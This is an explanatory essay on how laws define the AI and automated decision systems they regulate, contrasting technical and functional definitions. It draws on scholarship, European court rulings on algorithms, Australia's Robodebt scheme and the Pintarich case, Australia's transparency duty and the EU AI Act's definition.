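# Defining regulated AI systems by their role in decisions rather than by their technology

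## Two ways to say which systems a law covers

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) can define the systems it covers by their technology, for example as software that learns from data. It can also define them by the job they do, for example as software that helps someone decide who gets a loan, a flat or a place at a school. Many laws combine the two. The choice matters for the software that employers, lenders and public agencies use to sort people, because much of it is simple, and a definition based on modern machine learning can leave it out.

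An employer might score every job applicant from 0 to 100 and interview only those who score 70 or more. A vendor could build this tool in two ways. One version is a machine-learning model trained on the records of past applicants, and training sets how much each feature of a CV counts. In the other, a personnel manager types a table of points into a spreadsheet: 20 for a degree, 5 for each year of experience up to ten years, and 30 for a professional certificate. Someone with a degree, six years of experience and no certificate gets 50 points and no interview. The learned model might well reject the same person.

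A **technical definition** picks out systems by how they work, such as by learning from data or inferring their outputs. It covers the learned model but not the points table, because a person wrote every rule in the table. A **functional definition** picks out systems by what they do in a decision, whatever their technology, so it covers both.

Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, cites a real lawsuit over a spreadsheet. Idaho had used a formula in an Excel file to cut Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes or with disabilities, by 20 or 30 percent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The cuts worsened some plaintiffs' health, and the court found them unconstitutional. Richardson's proposal for laws that restrict government software would cover that formula, because it applies to systems that "use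 computation to aid or replace government decisions" affecting people's rights, liberties, safety or opportunities.

Scholars use the word "functional" in different senses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the definition in the EU's AI Act "functional, technology-neutral", meaning that it names no particular method. But that definition depends on whether a system "infers" how to generate its outputs, and Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, read this as a criterion about how the system came to have its structure. A table that a manager wrote by hand does not infer, so for the hiring tool the AI Act's definition is a technical one.

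### Why scholars doubt that "AI" can be defined for this purpose

Legal scholars say a definition can go wrong in two ways, by over-inclusion and by under-inclusion. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating for the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. If the purpose is to protect job applicants from unfair rejection, "software that learns from data" is under-inclusive because it leaves out the points table, and over-inclusive because it covers a program that learns to play chess.

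Schuett assessed existing definitions of AI against six requirements drawn mostly from EU and US law. He judged them over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, though he acknowledged that his assessment was subjective. He found it debatable whether they were understandable or practicable. They met only the requirement of flexibility, the ability to accommodate technical change, because some are decades old and they name no particular technology. He concluded that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define a law's scope. Instead, they should name the technique, application or capability that causes the risk, ideally in combination. His example is a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples).

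Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, go further and doubt that a right definition exists. They point to a California law that defines "bot" so broadly that carrying a smartphone might make a person one, and to US vehicle safety standards that presume a human driver and so may shut out self-driving cars. Their advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns". A legislature worried about dangerous driving should write rules about dangerous driving, so that nobody has to settle whether the car is a robot. Where a law must single out robots, they would have courts decide case by case what counts as one. If someone has to write a definition, they want regulators to do it and to treat it as temporary.

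Schuett likes the point about verbs but is unconvinced by the appeal to courts. Judges would have to build up a body of precise and understandable rulings, so in his view the difficulty would only move from legislators to judges. He attributes part of the disagreement to legal tradition, since lawyers from civil-law countries, himself included, expect statutes to contain definitions.

Some evidence also suggests that policymakers and engineers have different things in mind when they talk about AI. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed two groups of AI researchers, 98 and 86 people, and read 40 policy documents. Only 18 researchers in the larger survey wrote their own definition, so the second survey is the better guide. In that survey, 66 percent thought the most important mark of AI was reasoning or acting well by some formal standard,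 rather than thinking or acting like a person. Of the definitions in the policy documents, 57 percent compared AI with people, and 15 of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

Krafft and colleagues worry that a human-like picture of AI draws attention to future machines and away from tools already in use. They cite earlier work in which city employees did not class automated licence plate readers as AI, although 80 percent of the researchers in their own survey did. The documents they studied were guidelines and policy papers from 2017 to 2019, not statutes. The AI Act's definition makes no comparison with people, so the gap has probably narrowed in legislation. Still, an official who does not think of a tool as AI will not think to apply an AI law to it.

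### The case for describing the technology

The best argument for a technical definition is that someone can check early whether a system meets it. Before the first sale, the vendor of the hiring tool knows whether a training procedure set the weights, but not whether a given customer will let recruiters overrule the score. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, generally prefer to regulate uses, but they grant that technical criteria can be objective, easy to verify and the same for everyone, and that they let a regulator step in before anyone deploys the system.

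Some harms also come from the technology itself. An applicant's lawyer can read the points table in a minute and object to the 30 points for a certificate. Nobody can read a model with millions of weights that way, so duties to test and document the model serve the purpose that disclosure alone would serve for the table. Unlike a fixed table, a model that keeps learning after the sale can drift away from the version the vendor tested. Schuett thinks a recruiting system that uses a simple statistical method poses different risks from one that uses supervised learning, and he criticised the first draft of the AI Act for treating them alike.

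Wang and colleagues would allow technical criteria as a last resort, on three conditions. Rules about use must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the costs. They have in mind risks such as help with making biological weapons. Hiring tools seem unlikely to meet the first condition, since employment law has regulated hiring decisions for decades without defining AI.

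The claim that technical definitions are easy to check is also weaker than it looks. Schuett calls it easy to tell whether a system uses a given technique. Poretschkin and Naeven studied the scorecards with which banks rate borrowers, and these are points tables much like the one in the spreadsheet. They sort systems into five levels by how far data shape them:

- At level 0 a person fixes every rule in advance.
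- At level 1 a person fixes the form of the calculation and data set the numbers in it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method behind many scorecards, belongs here.
- At level 2 data also select among options that a person has listed, such as which factors to include.
- At level 3 data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
- At level 4 data even determine the features with which the system works, as in neural networks.

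The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act leaves it unclear whether level 1 counts as inference. So if two spreadsheets held identical tables, the law might cover the one whose numbers came from a regression but not the one whose numbers a manager made up. An inspector would need to know how each table was built, and Poretschkin and Naeven add that the role of human experts during development can also affect whether the law covers a system.

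### The case for describing the role

The argument for functional definitions starts from the person affected by the decision. A rejected applicant loses the interview whichever version the employer bought. *What's in a Name?*, a collection of definitions by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, says that a less complex system can be just as harmful or inaccurate. Schuett is right that simple and learned systems can fail in different ways, but that is a much stronger reason to attach different duties to them than to leave the simple ones out altogether. The Idaho formula shows what could happen if a law left them out.

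Richardson objects to definitions that list techniques such as "linear regression" or "neural networks", partly because they tie the law to the methods of the day and partly because they presume that judges and officials know what the terms mean. A list of techniques also lets companies avoid the law by switching to a technique that isn't on it. Wang and colleagues give an example from farming, where EU legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, with results that may be no safer. A vendor of hiring tools could similarly train a model, copy its main patterns into a table and sell the table.

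A law that defines systems by their role in decisions, however, has to specify when software is deciding. This is hard because in most workplaces software does part of the work and a person does the rest. Wang and colleagues observe that technical criteria tend to be rules, often with a number in them, while criteria about use are more often open standards. Rules are easier to apply than standards but also easier to evade, and much of the argument between supporters of the two approaches is about that tradeoff.

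### How large a part the software must play

The part of a functional definition that settles this is its role test, the phrase that says how much the system must contribute to the decision. Six phrases recur in laws and court rulings. Suppose the employer now has a recruiter who sees the score. From narrowest to broadest, the tests would catch the tool in these situations:

| Role test | What must be true of the hiring tool |
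|---|---|
| Solely | No person plays a real part. Anyone below 70 gets an automatic rejection. |
| Replace or substantially replace | A recruiter may be present, but the score takes the place of the recruiter's own judgment. |
| Draws strongly on | The recruiter makes the final decision and gives the score heavy weight, so a low score nearly always means rejection. |
| Substantial factor | The score is one of the important reasons for the outcome, alongside others. |
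| Materially influence | The score makes a real difference to the outcome, even if other reasons weigh more. |
| Assist or support | The recruiter has the score to work with, whether or not it changes anything. |

These phrases are ordered by the ordinary meaning of their words. A statute or a court can define any of them differently and so move it up or down the order. Neighbouring phrases also overlap, especially "substantial factor" and "materially influence".

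Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is at the narrow end of the range. It concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". The UK's current version defines "solely" as "no meaningful human involvement", according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), and lets a minister specify what counts as meaningful. Canada's directive on government systems is near the broad end, covering technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgment.

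A broad test covers more than anyone wants to regulate. If a law covers software that "assists" a hiring decision, it may also cover the calendar a recruiter uses to book interviews. Richardson suggests matching the breadth of the definition to the duties a law imposes, with a broad definition for laws that only study or list government systems and a narrower one for laws that ban systems or require audits. She also considers exemptions for email spam filters and accounting software. Her narrower definition still uses the phrase "aid or replace", so it limits the kinds of system and effect that count but keeps the role test broad.

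### Three questions to put to any definition

**Does the definition capture partial automation?** The hiring tool is an easy case because it produces a score. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI, describes a less visible case. The AI drafts the job description and the rubric for judging candidates, and it processes the interviews and CVs to which recruiters then apply the rubric. Each task looks clerical, and the recruiter can truthfully claim to have made the final choice. A law that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated systems would therefore miss this use of AI. Even "substantial factor" is awkward to apply when the software has shaped the whole comparison and there is no single output to weigh.

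**Does it resist evasion?** Evasion means changing the system, its paperwork or the human step around it so that the law no longer applies but the effect on people stays the same. Under a technical definition, the obvious way to do this is to change the software, as with the table copied from a model. Under a narrow role test, it is easier to change the human step by paying someone to click "approve" on each rejection. *Unequal Uncertainty* reports that critics of the UK provision fear it rewards this kind of token involvement. Under a broad role test, the law still applies despite the extra click, so an employer would have to argue that the score did not really matter.

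Technical definitions and role tests differ in who can apply them, when, and with what evidence. A legal definition has to set "clear, enforceable boundaries", as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) puts it, so someone must be able to tell whether a system is covered. The provider, the company that builds or sells the tool, can apply a technical definition before the sale from its own design records. A role test usually needs facts that only the deployer (the employer that uses the tool) has, and only once the tool is running. If the employer alone makes that judgment, the law may have little effect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites research that found limited effects from New York City's hiring law, which gives employers discretion over whether they are in scope. If an employer there has published no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it has broken the law or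 decided that the law does not apply.

Under a role test, the best evidence is probably a log of what recruiters did with the scores. If they departed from the score twice in a thousand applications, the score looks close to decisive. But recruiters who read every file carefully and happened to agree with the scores would produce the same log, so a court or regulator would also want to know how long each review took and what other information the recruiters had.

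## Courts that had to define the technology: a pacemaker tender and self-learning algorithms

Judges sometimes have to define a technical term because a public buyer or legislature used it without explaining it. In an Italian tender, a bidder's score depended on the meaning of "algorithm". Courts in France and at EU level faced the more consequential question of whether public authorities may use software that rewrites its own rules.

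### Fifteen points or seven

An Italian public buyer ran a national tender for high-end pacemakers. One scoring criterion was an algorithm for the "prevention+treatment" of atrial tachyarrhythmias, which are abnormally fast rhythms in the upper chambers of the heart. A device earned 15 points for having both kinds of algorithm and 7 for having only one. For treatment, Abbott's pacemaker offered noninvasive program stimulation (NIPS), which a specialist runs in the clinic with the pacemaker connected to outside equipment. The tender commission reserved the full score for algorithms that work automatically, so it gave Abbott 7 points. Abbott sued.

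The regional administrative court in Milan sided with Abbott in judgment 843/2021. Its definition of an algorithm, reproduced in Benelli's *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza amministrativa* (2025), is a finite sequence of clear instructions that someone or something can follow mechanically to reach a given result. The court's examples included Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor and a cooking recipe. NIPS counted as an algorithm even though a person had to start it. The court classed a pacemaker's ability to recognise the arrhythmia and begin treatment unprompted as artificial intelligence, and the tender documents did not require that ability.

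On 25 November 2021 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, reversed this in judgment 7891/2021. It accepted the Milan court's definition as correct but found it far too broad for this tender (Filicetti, 2023, *Sulla definizione di algoritmo*). The Council held that an algorithm in a technological system necessarily involves automation, meaning systems of action and control that reduce human intervention. AI differs because it involves machine learning, in which the system keeps working out new criteria of inference from data instead of only applying preset rules. A pacemaker that detects a rhythm and responds by preset rules is therefore automated but not AI.

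The Council based its reversal on the buyer's purpose. The buyer had asked for high-end devices and offered about twice the points for having both functions, so it made no sense to give the top score to software that depends entirely on a person. Abbott made the fair reply that the documents never mentioned "automatic" and that bidders should be able to rely on the wording. The Council agreed that clear wording normally comes first, but it treated this clause as a statement of the buyer's preference, not as a condition for taking part. Abbott also argued that its rival's device had no automatic treatment either. But the commission, made up of clinicians and biomedical engineers, had found that the rival device automatically counteracts a rhythm that precedes fibrillation, and the Council saw no obvious error in that finding.

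The Council's definition of AI had little effect on the outcome, although commentators have concentrated on it. The choice between 15 points and 7 depended on whether a clinician had to start the treatment. The judges therefore settled a dispute over a technical word by looking at how person and machine divided the job.

Fidanza (2022), in *Sul concetto di intelligenza artificiale*, objects that the Council's definition equates AI with machine learning. It leaves out systems that reason from hand-written logic or stored knowledge, which were the main examples of AI in the second half of the twentieth century. Paolucci (2022), in *Algoritmi e intelligenza artificiale alla ricerca di una definizione*, points out that automation belongs both to the Council's "modern" algorithm and to AI, which blurs the border between them. Paolucci worries that a badly placed border either burdens simple automated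 tools or exempts systems that look harmless but intrude on people's rights just as much. Under the Council's test, the hiring spreadsheet that rejects everyone below 70 would be an algorithm but not AI. Italian legislation no longer depends on that test, since a law of September 2025 refers to the definition in the EU's AI Act.

### Software that rewrites its own rules

France's Constitutional Council had to decide whether a new data protection law could let public authorities make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. The law's challengers argued that a self-learning algorithm might revise the rules it applies, so the authority would not know which rules had produced its decision. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the law but barred authorities from using that kind of algorithm as the sole basis for a decision.

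The Council reasoned that an authority that lets software assess someone's situation has not given up its power to make the rules, provided that the software applies rules and criteria the authority fixed beforehand. The authority must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the software treated their case. The Council therefore held that an algorithm able to revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the authority in charge cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision.

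An authority that wants to decide by algorithm alone has to show four things:

- The decision states openly that an algorithm produced it, and the authority discloses the algorithm's main characteristics on request.
- The person can appeal within the administration, and whoever hears the appeal does not rely on the algorithm alone. A court can also demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The processing uses no sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.
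- The authority controls the system and its changes well enough to explain the individual result.

This rule depends on both a technical property of the algorithm and its role in the decision. Officials may still use a self-revising algorithm as an aid, and the words about control and validation can be read to allow a system whose changes the authority approves before they take effect.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the EU's Court of Justice went further in one respect. The case came from Belgium and concerned the directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. Under the directive, a national unit compares these data with police databases or with "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review each match individually before the unit passes it on. The court read "pre-determined"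 as ruling out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

So the Court excluded these systems even though a person checks every match. It reasoned that the check might be worthless, because the technology is so opaque that it could be impossible to find out why the program flagged a passenger. The reviewer would then have nothing to test the match against, and a passenger who suspected discrimination might have no effective way to prove it in court. A recruiter who receives a rejection flag with no reasons is in much the same position as the reviewer.

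A passenger unit that avoids machine learning must still show that its criteria are specific and proportionate, that officials review them regularly, and that the criteria count circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as against. It needs clear rules for the officials who check matches, and records of all the processing, including those checks. The authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure, but passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

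### When it makes sense to name the technology

These two rulings contain the best argument for a technical definition. People who contest a decision can argue that the rule is unlawful or that the authority applied it wrongly, but they need to know the rule to make either argument. An applicant rejected under the points table can point out that she has seven years of experience, not six. She can't make that kind of argument against software that nobody can interpret and whose weights have just changed. A role test misses this difference because it treats the table and the model alike. IRPA's *L'uso dell'algoritmo e le minori tutele procedimentali*, a note from an Italian research institute on public administration, also finds human control harder to guarantee for machine learning and deep learning than for algorithms that follow an explicit model.

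However, a system's opacity is separate from its ability to change itself. A vendor could train a neural network once, freeze it and sell it. The wording of both rulings seems not to cover this network, because it no longer changes itself, yet it may be as opaque as any system the judges had in mind. A spreadsheet that recalculates its points every night from the latest hires does change itself, but anyone can print out today's table. The Court's reasons about opacity would apply to the frozen network, and *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, describes the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria, which would cover more than systems that keep changing in use. The judgment does not settle whether the limit extends that far, and a legislature that copied its language would leave the same question open.

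Secrecy, like learning, can prevent an authority from stating its rule. Under the French decision, an authority may not decide by an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret. This applies to a table typed by hand as much as to a trained model.

In a later Italian case, the authority pleaded ignorance rather than secrecy. Botti (2026), in *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti*, describes the Council of State's judgment 4929/2025, on a request by private parties to see the file behind someone else's regional farm subsidies. The administration replied that a central system assessed the subsidies by fully automated algorithms, and that it could get the data only by instructing the body that ran the system. The Council held that the authority responsible for paying the subsidies could not use its ignorance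 of these mechanisms as an excuse.

That judgment also moved away from the sharp line of 2021. It grouped everything "from algorithms to so-called machine learning" as artificial intelligence and applied the same principles to all of it: people must be able to know and understand the decision, a machine must not take it alone, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The two judgments do not strictly conflict, because how to score a pacemaker is a different question, but they suggest that a definition written for one purpose works poorly for another. The French Constitutional Council took a similarly broad approach to university admissions in 2020, without distinguishing software that learned from software that did not. It allowed universities to keep their selection methods confidential during the procedure, but required access to the criteria afterwards, including the extent to which algorithms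 had played a part.

Another Italian judgment of 2025, the Council of State's 4857/2025 (quoted by Benelli), distinguished algorithmic decisions from algorithms that merely support decisions left strictly to people. The court added that even supporting tools affect how an authority must run its procedures. Like other role tests, this one can be evaded through token human involvement.

On this evidence, a technical definition suits a narrow prohibition, such as a ban on making decisions with software that can change its own rules unsupervised. The duty to explain should still cover every system, because the harm comes from the lack of an explanation, and self-learning is only one reason an explanation may be missing.

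### A rule that everyone can read

Rules that are fixed and published can still be wrong. After excluding self-learning systems, the CJEU found in the same judgment that automated screening by fixed criteria has "a fairly substantial margin of error", partly because it uses unverified data. It also held that neutral wording is not enough if the criteria put people of a particular religion or ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage. Officials must therefore check for discriminatory results as well as mistaken matches.

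The points table could fail in this way. Five points for each year of experience looks neutral, but it gives fewer points to applicants who left work to raise children, most of whom may well be women. Everybody can read the rule, but because it gives the same answer every time, it repeats a bad choice in every case. The regional administrative court in Naples praised that consistency in judgment 7003/2022, since no official's bias can alter the result. It also recognised that choosing the parameters is itself subjective, and so required authorities to apply their safeguards at the design stage. The Council of State had made the related point in judgment 881/2020 that selecting the data and criteria involves value choices, whether or not anyone notices making them.

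Simple software can also depart from the law it is supposed to carry out. Botti quotes an Italian ruling in which the judges complained that a program meant to speed up the application of the law had ended up replacing it, and that its rigidity worked against the citizen. A ban on self-learning systems would not have helped there, nor would it have stopped Idaho's Medicaid formula or Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple software to raise unlawful debts.

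## Robodebt: unlawful debts from simple software in Australia

Under the Robodebt scheme, from July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government billed welfare recipients for benefits it believed they should not have received. It calculated the amounts largely by dividing a year's income by 26. The scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business reported in *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

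### How an average became a debt

A person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wanted to find people who had under-reported their earnings, but the tax office's figures were annual. The department bridged the gap in four steps:

- It took the person's employment income for the year from tax-office records.
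- It divided the total by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.
- It recalculated each benefit payment with this average in place of the earnings the person had reported.
- It claimed the difference as an overpayment unless the person could prove their real earnings, for instance with old payslips.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims a benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings for those months. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight.

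| Each fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | not claimed | $50 |

The calculation shows an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a bill for $5,850. She owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. Averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. An annual total could show that a case was worth checking. BTW Media explains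 that the department's error was to treat a reason for checking as proof of a debt. A clerk using the same method by hand would have calculated the same debts, but more slowly.

Deanna Amato sued in the Federal Court after the government took her tax refund to pay an alleged debt. The government conceded, and on 27 November 2019 the court declared by consent that averaged tax data, without other evidence, could not establish that she owed the money. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

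A class action followed. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved its settlement in 2021, found that the government had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people. The government repaid the money, cancelled the outstanding debts and paid $112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million, after lawyers for the group reopened the case with evidence from the inquiry.

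That inquiry was a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Officials had recognised while designing the policy that it needed a change in the law, but they went ahead without one. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. Tribunals struck down the use of averaging in numerous individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia recounts in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department carried on with the scheme.

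### Whether an AI law would have covered it

A technical definition of AI would almost certainly not have covered Robodebt. People wrote all of its rules in advance, and none of the formula was learned from data, so the system is at the lowest of Poretschkin and Naeven's five levels. The EU's definition seems to leave out even some simple systems that make predictions, and Colorado's law has an exclusion for spreadsheets.

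Robodebt was already illegal under social security law, which was enough to defeat it in court. Supporters of technical definitions could therefore argue that an AI law with a wider scope would have added a second prohibition to one that officials were ignoring. This argument has some merit, but the existing prohibition took more than four years to stop the scheme, largely because each recipient had to contest a bill without necessarily knowing how the department had calculated it. Duties to test a system before use, or to explain its results, could have exposed the averaging sooner, and such duties apply only to systems within a law's scope.

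The Royal Commission was more worried about future systems. It warned that complex AI could do even greater harm because of its speed and scale and because its failures would be harder to trace, according to iTnews's *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. However, Robodebt continued even though its failure was easy to trace.

A role test limited to "solely" automated decisions would also have been too narrow. Compliance officers still worked on the cases in the scheme's early stages, so the test might have covered only the version the department moved online in 2016, although both versions relied on averaged income. An officer approving each bill would not have helped the woman in the example unless the officer had asked for her payslips.

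### A letter that was not a decision

A role test assesses what software contributes to a decision, so it works only if the law recognises that a decision was made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether there had been a decision.

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated and sent a letter that Celantano never read. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included an estimate of the interest. Pintarich took the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the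 due date. The office then told him that it was still considering the interest, and in May 2015 it demanded another $344,604.90.

Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled the rest of the interest, so the office had no power to decide the matter again. Two of the three judges, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with his reading of the letter but ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich more time to pay but had reached no conclusion on the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might look unfair but thought such cases were unlikely to happen often.

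Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the majority had taken a description of how people usually decide, from a refugee case about a different question, and turned it into a requirement. He warned that this description might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. On that test, Pintarich should have won. Kerr reasoned that Celantano was doing his job, just as if he had dictated a letter, received a faulty version from the typist and signed it unread. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare and pointed out that the bank had also relied on the letter.

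Kerr's test suits automated administration better, because a citizen who receives a letter cannot see whether an official thought about it. Under this test, agencies would have to accept some of their software's mistakes, or use whatever powers the law gives them to correct a decision. That seems fair when the agency chose the software.

However, the ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. Both sides accepted that the power to cancel interest required a decision, and the majority allowed that its general description of a decision might not suit every legal question. Pintarich also raised arguments based on contract and estoppel (a rule that can hold people to assurances others have relied on), but too late for the court to consider them.

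Even so, the majority's approach would be a serious problem for a functional definition. If a decision requires a human mental process, a law on "decisions made solely by software" covers nothing, and the more an agency automates, the fewer of its actions count as decisions that can be regulated. A Robodebt bill could fall outside such a law because no officer had considered it, even though that was what made the bill objectionable. The recipient might argue that a debt without a decision is invalid, but might also find that there was no decision to appeal.

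Legislatures can fix this by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Kerr cited an Australian example from the law on business names. The country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), has identified 23 federal agencies whose statutes authorise automated decisions.

### A duty that covers any "computer program"

Australia's newest rule avoids both problems, since it neither defines AI nor requires a human decision-maker. From 10 December 2026 many organisations must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty binds federal agencies and most organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million. It applies when three conditions are met, as set out in the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026):

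- The organisation has "arranged for a computer program to make" a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" one.
- It is reasonable to expect that the decision could "significantly affect the rights or interests" of a person.
- The program uses personal information about that individual.

The policy must then list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they do something substantially and directly related to the decision. Parliament has accepted for this purpose that a program can decide, since it refers to decisions "made solely by the operation of such computer programs". The requirement also covers refusing or failing to decide, and decisions in a person's favour.

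"Computer program" has its ordinary meaning and includes fixed rules as well as machine learning. Some businesses objected that this is too broad, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*. The reply is that the role test limits what is covered. "Substantially" means that the program's contribution is a key factor in the human decision, and "directly" means that it has a direct connection with the decision. This test is close to "substantial factor" on the scale of role tests.

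The OAIC illustrates the test with Excel. The duty applies if a formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline and the score is a key factor in who gets help first. It does not apply to a formula that only works out someone's age from a date of birth. The contrast is helpful but not always reliable, because age can settle the whole claim for a benefit with an age limit. Robodebt's division by 26 was hardly more complicated than working out an age, but it mattered because the department treated the answer as proof. An organisation that classifies its formulas by complexity will therefore get the test wrong.

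The OAIC released its final guidance on 30 September 2026, with a statement titled *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*. HopgoodGanim Lawyers explain in *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* that the guidance can cover spreadsheets with automated formulas, and that a person's final approval does not by itself take a system out of scope. Relevant factors include how much the decision-maker relies on the output, whether anyone can override it, and how closely the program fits into the process. The employer with the points table would therefore have to disclose it if recruiters usually follow the scores, even though a recruiter signs every rejection.

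The duty falls on whoever arranges for the program to be used in the decision. An employer that buys a system to rank applicants is covered, but a company that only develops and hosts such software for others may not be. This leaves the party that knows how people use the output to decide whether the duty applies. Employers therefore still decide whether they are covered, which is the weakness already seen in New York City.

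The duty is also light. It gives people no right to a human review, an individual notice or an explanation of a particular result, and organisations need not publish source code or commercially confidential details. If it had applied in 2016, it would very probably have covered Robodebt. The department would have had to disclose that programs used income data to raise debts, but apparently not that they divided annual income by 26, so the privacy policy might not have shown recipients why their debts were wrong.

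### Reform of government decisions

The Royal Commission recommended measures beyond disclosure, including a new legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review for the people affected, as The Standard reported in *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on government use of automated decisions from November 2024 to January 2025, and in May 2026 the OAIC still described that work as under way.

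Western Australia has moved faster. Since 1 July 2026, state law has required public bodies that use automated processing of personal information for significant decisions to notify the people concerned, explain on request how they use it, and let people ask for human intervention.

It is hard to find out which federal agencies use automated decision-making. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of the 23 agencies legally authorised to automate decisions, and reported the results in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Four agencies disclosed automated decisions in the information that the act requires them to publish. Two more seemed likely to be using them without disclosing it there. The OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 used automated decisions. It recommended that agencies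 name every type of automation they use, from simple calculators to machine learning.

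## The EU AI Act: a definition of AI followed by a list of uses

Australia's new duty applies to any computer program that plays a key part in an important decision. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also has a list of important decisions and a test of how much a tool influences them, but neither matters unless the tool counts as AI. A tool for deciding about people is "high-risk" under the Act if it meets three conditions:

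1. It fits the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1).
2. Its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or scoring borrowers.
3. It does not qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), which is for tools that do not materially influence the outcome of decisions.

The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, make sure it performs accurately and allow for human oversight. AI in regulated products, such as a safety component of a machine, can also be classed as high-risk under a separate rule. The Act imposes no obligations for most other AI systems. Because the definition of AI comes first, the Act does not cover a tool that falls outside it, however important the decision.

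### What it means to "infer"

The definition has seven elements, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) discuss each in turn. The last column below applies them to the hiring manager's hand-typed points table.

| Element | The Commission's reading | Does the typed points table meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | It runs on hardware and software. | Yes |
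| Varying levels of autonomy | It can produce an output without a person controlling that output by hand. | Probably |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional, because the text says "may". | Not needed |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | It has goals, which a developer may code in or which its behaviour may reveal. | Probably |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Its builder used an AI technique. | No |
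| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Its output is of one of these four kinds. | Yes |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Its output has effects outside the system. | Yes |

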